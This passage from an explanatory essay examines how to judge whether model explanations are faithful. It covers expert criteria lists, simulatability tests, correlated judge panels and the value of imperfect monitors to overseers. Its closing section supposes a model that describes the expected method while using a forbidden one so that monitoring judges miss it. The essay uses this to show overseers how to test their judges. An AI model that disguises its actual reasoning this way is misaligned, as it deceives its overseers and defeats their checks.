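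More references also give a bad explanation more chances to pass. If the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly matching it to each reference, and these errors are independent, the judge will match it to at least one of three references 27% of the time. The increase would be smaller if the errors tended to occur together.

Experts can instead list the considerations that any good explanation must contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), they wrote at least 20 weighted criteria for each moral dilemma, and a second expert reviewed the criteria. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, separates indispensable points from those that only strengthen an answer, so an explanation can omit an optional point without failing.

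With a list of requirements, a judge decides whether one explanation has adequate grounds rather than whether two explanations have the same grounds. If a list for the whale question required "a trait that whales have and fish lack", its author would probably accept both the air and milk rationales. That works for checking an answer against expert standards. For a faithfulness test, the list has to name the known cause of the answer, such as the planted hint, and a sound argument that leaves it out should fail.

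Lists of criteria also have gaps. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write criteria for the *MoReBench* dilemmas. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' content, but the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72%, so the models had evidently left out points they could have identified. On another 100 dilemmas, lists by 11 models contained 5,748 considerations missing from the experts' lists, while the experts' lists contained 2,542 missing from the models' lists. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific under the benchmark's own rules. Rewording these criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, with no change to their answers.

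Zhu and Lazar used embeddings and a model judge to decide when two criteria made the same point, so their counts depend on the kind of matching that the lists were supposed to make easier. The same problem arises in grading proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs its grader to match the steps of an unexpected method to items in the marking scheme that play the "same logical role". This is fairer than demanding the expected steps, but the grader must judge sameness for every step. When Ma and colleagues reviewed their automated grader's errors, they found that it sometimes rewarded proofs that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false.

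### Predicting answers instead of comparing texts

Simulatability tests do not use a reference explanation. A reader sees a question and a model's answer and explanation, then predicts what the model will answer when the question changes. If the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The reader also makes a prediction without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

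Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express this as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five models to make the predictions. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction error. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%. Each question had only two possible answers, so nobody had to judge whether a prediction matched the answer in meaning.

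For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader comparing the first explanation with an ethicist's answer might have found nothing wrong with it.

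In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B misread a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A predictor then had to predict whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including natural-language autoencoders, did not improve its accuracy. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

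Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared six types of explanation. Three small models answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Four of the explanation types came from software that estimates which parts of the passage influenced the answer. The other two were the model's own: a chain of thought written before the answer and an explanation written after it. DeepSeek-R1 repeated the predictions for one of the models, Llama-3-8B:

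| Explanation | Gain, GPT-5-mini (points) | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 (points) | Exact agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 | 52.7% |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 28.6% |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 3.9 | 35.9% |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35.2% |
| Influential parts, reworded by a model | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14.2% |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 31.9% |

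Chains of thought helped most for both predictors and all three models. But much of the gain may have come from facts about the passage. The published prompts give the predictor both questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage supplies useful information even if it doesn't reveal how the model reasons. Even a sentence picked at random added 4.5 points. Llama's chains of thought also added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini used them to predict *other* models' answers, so perhaps three-quarters of the 24-point gain was not specific to Llama.

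Matching is also a problem in the last column, because the predictors wrote free text and someone has to decide whether a prediction agrees with the model's real answer or with another prediction. For chains of thought, the two predictors gave exactly the same text 53% of the time. In another 23% of cases, one predicted an answer and the other predicted that the model would decline to answer, which is a real disagreement. In the remaining 25%, both predicted an answer but the text differed. Exact matching can't tell whether such a pair differs only in wording, like "in 1263" and "1263", or gives two different dates.

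Researchers can avoid this by limiting the possible answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the predictor chooses a single letter. Karvonen and colleagues use yes-or-no questions about measured changes, although something still has to decide whether each response shows the behaviour. These designs work well for diagnoses and multiple-choice questions but are harder to apply to essays or proofs.

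Even a perfect simulatability test would not show that two explanations have the same grounds, because different reasoning can lead to the same predictions, as in Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs. The test measures what a reader can do with an explanation, which is often closer to what an overseer needs.

### Using several judges

A panel of judges improves on a single judge only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

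effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label natural language inference items, and compared the labels with the majority choice of 100 people. The errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, when independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

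Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, so ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and letting models debate their verdicts made them less accurate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a similar lack of variety among AI reviewers of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

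In the example with 10,000 explanations, an overseer might act only when two judges both flag an explanation. If the judges' errors were independent, they would both flag 180 explanations, 81 of them (45%) correctly. With the correlation that Kohli found, they would both flag about 532, only 16% of them correctly. That is still twice the share for a single judge, so a second judge can be worth having even when its errors overlap with the first one's.

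For hint tests, Young recommends reporting the range of results across several judges, but this range is not a margin of error. Judges that share a blind spot will give a narrow range that excludes the true value. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the two PPI++ estimates were close to each other, at 14.9 and 13.7 points, but far from the true value of 4.8. A range is easier to interpret if researchers also report each judge's instructions and its sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled cases from each model.

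### When an imperfect judge still helps

An overseer can reasonably reply that imperfect information is better than none. If experts have time to check 1,080 explanations, they will find about 11 departures by choosing at random and 90 by following the judge's flags. A flag multiplies the odds of a departure by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 here, so the probability rises from 1% to 8.3%. For an unflagged explanation, it falls to 0.11%. Mayne and colleagues make a similar case for models' explanations of themselves, which improved predictions for all 18 models even though they were often misleading.

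This reply holds as long as the judge flags departures at a higher rate than matches among the texts it is reading, and someone can follow up the flags. It supports treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, but not as a verdict on one explanation. It also gives little assurance about the unflagged explanations. If experts checked 500 of the 8,920 at random, they would have a better than even chance of finding none of the 10 missed departures.

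The reply fails if the most important departures also look the most like the reference. Suppose a model has learned to describe the expected method whenever it uses a forbidden one, so that the judge flags only 5% of its departures while still flagging 10% of honest explanations. Only 0.5% of flagged explanations are then departures, compared with 1% of all explanations, so reviewers would find more departures by checking explanations at random than by checking the same number of flagged ones. An overseer can test for this by adding explanations with known departures, including some that closely imitate the reference, and counting how many the judge flags. The result will be too optimistic if the model disguises its departures better than the testers disguise theirs.
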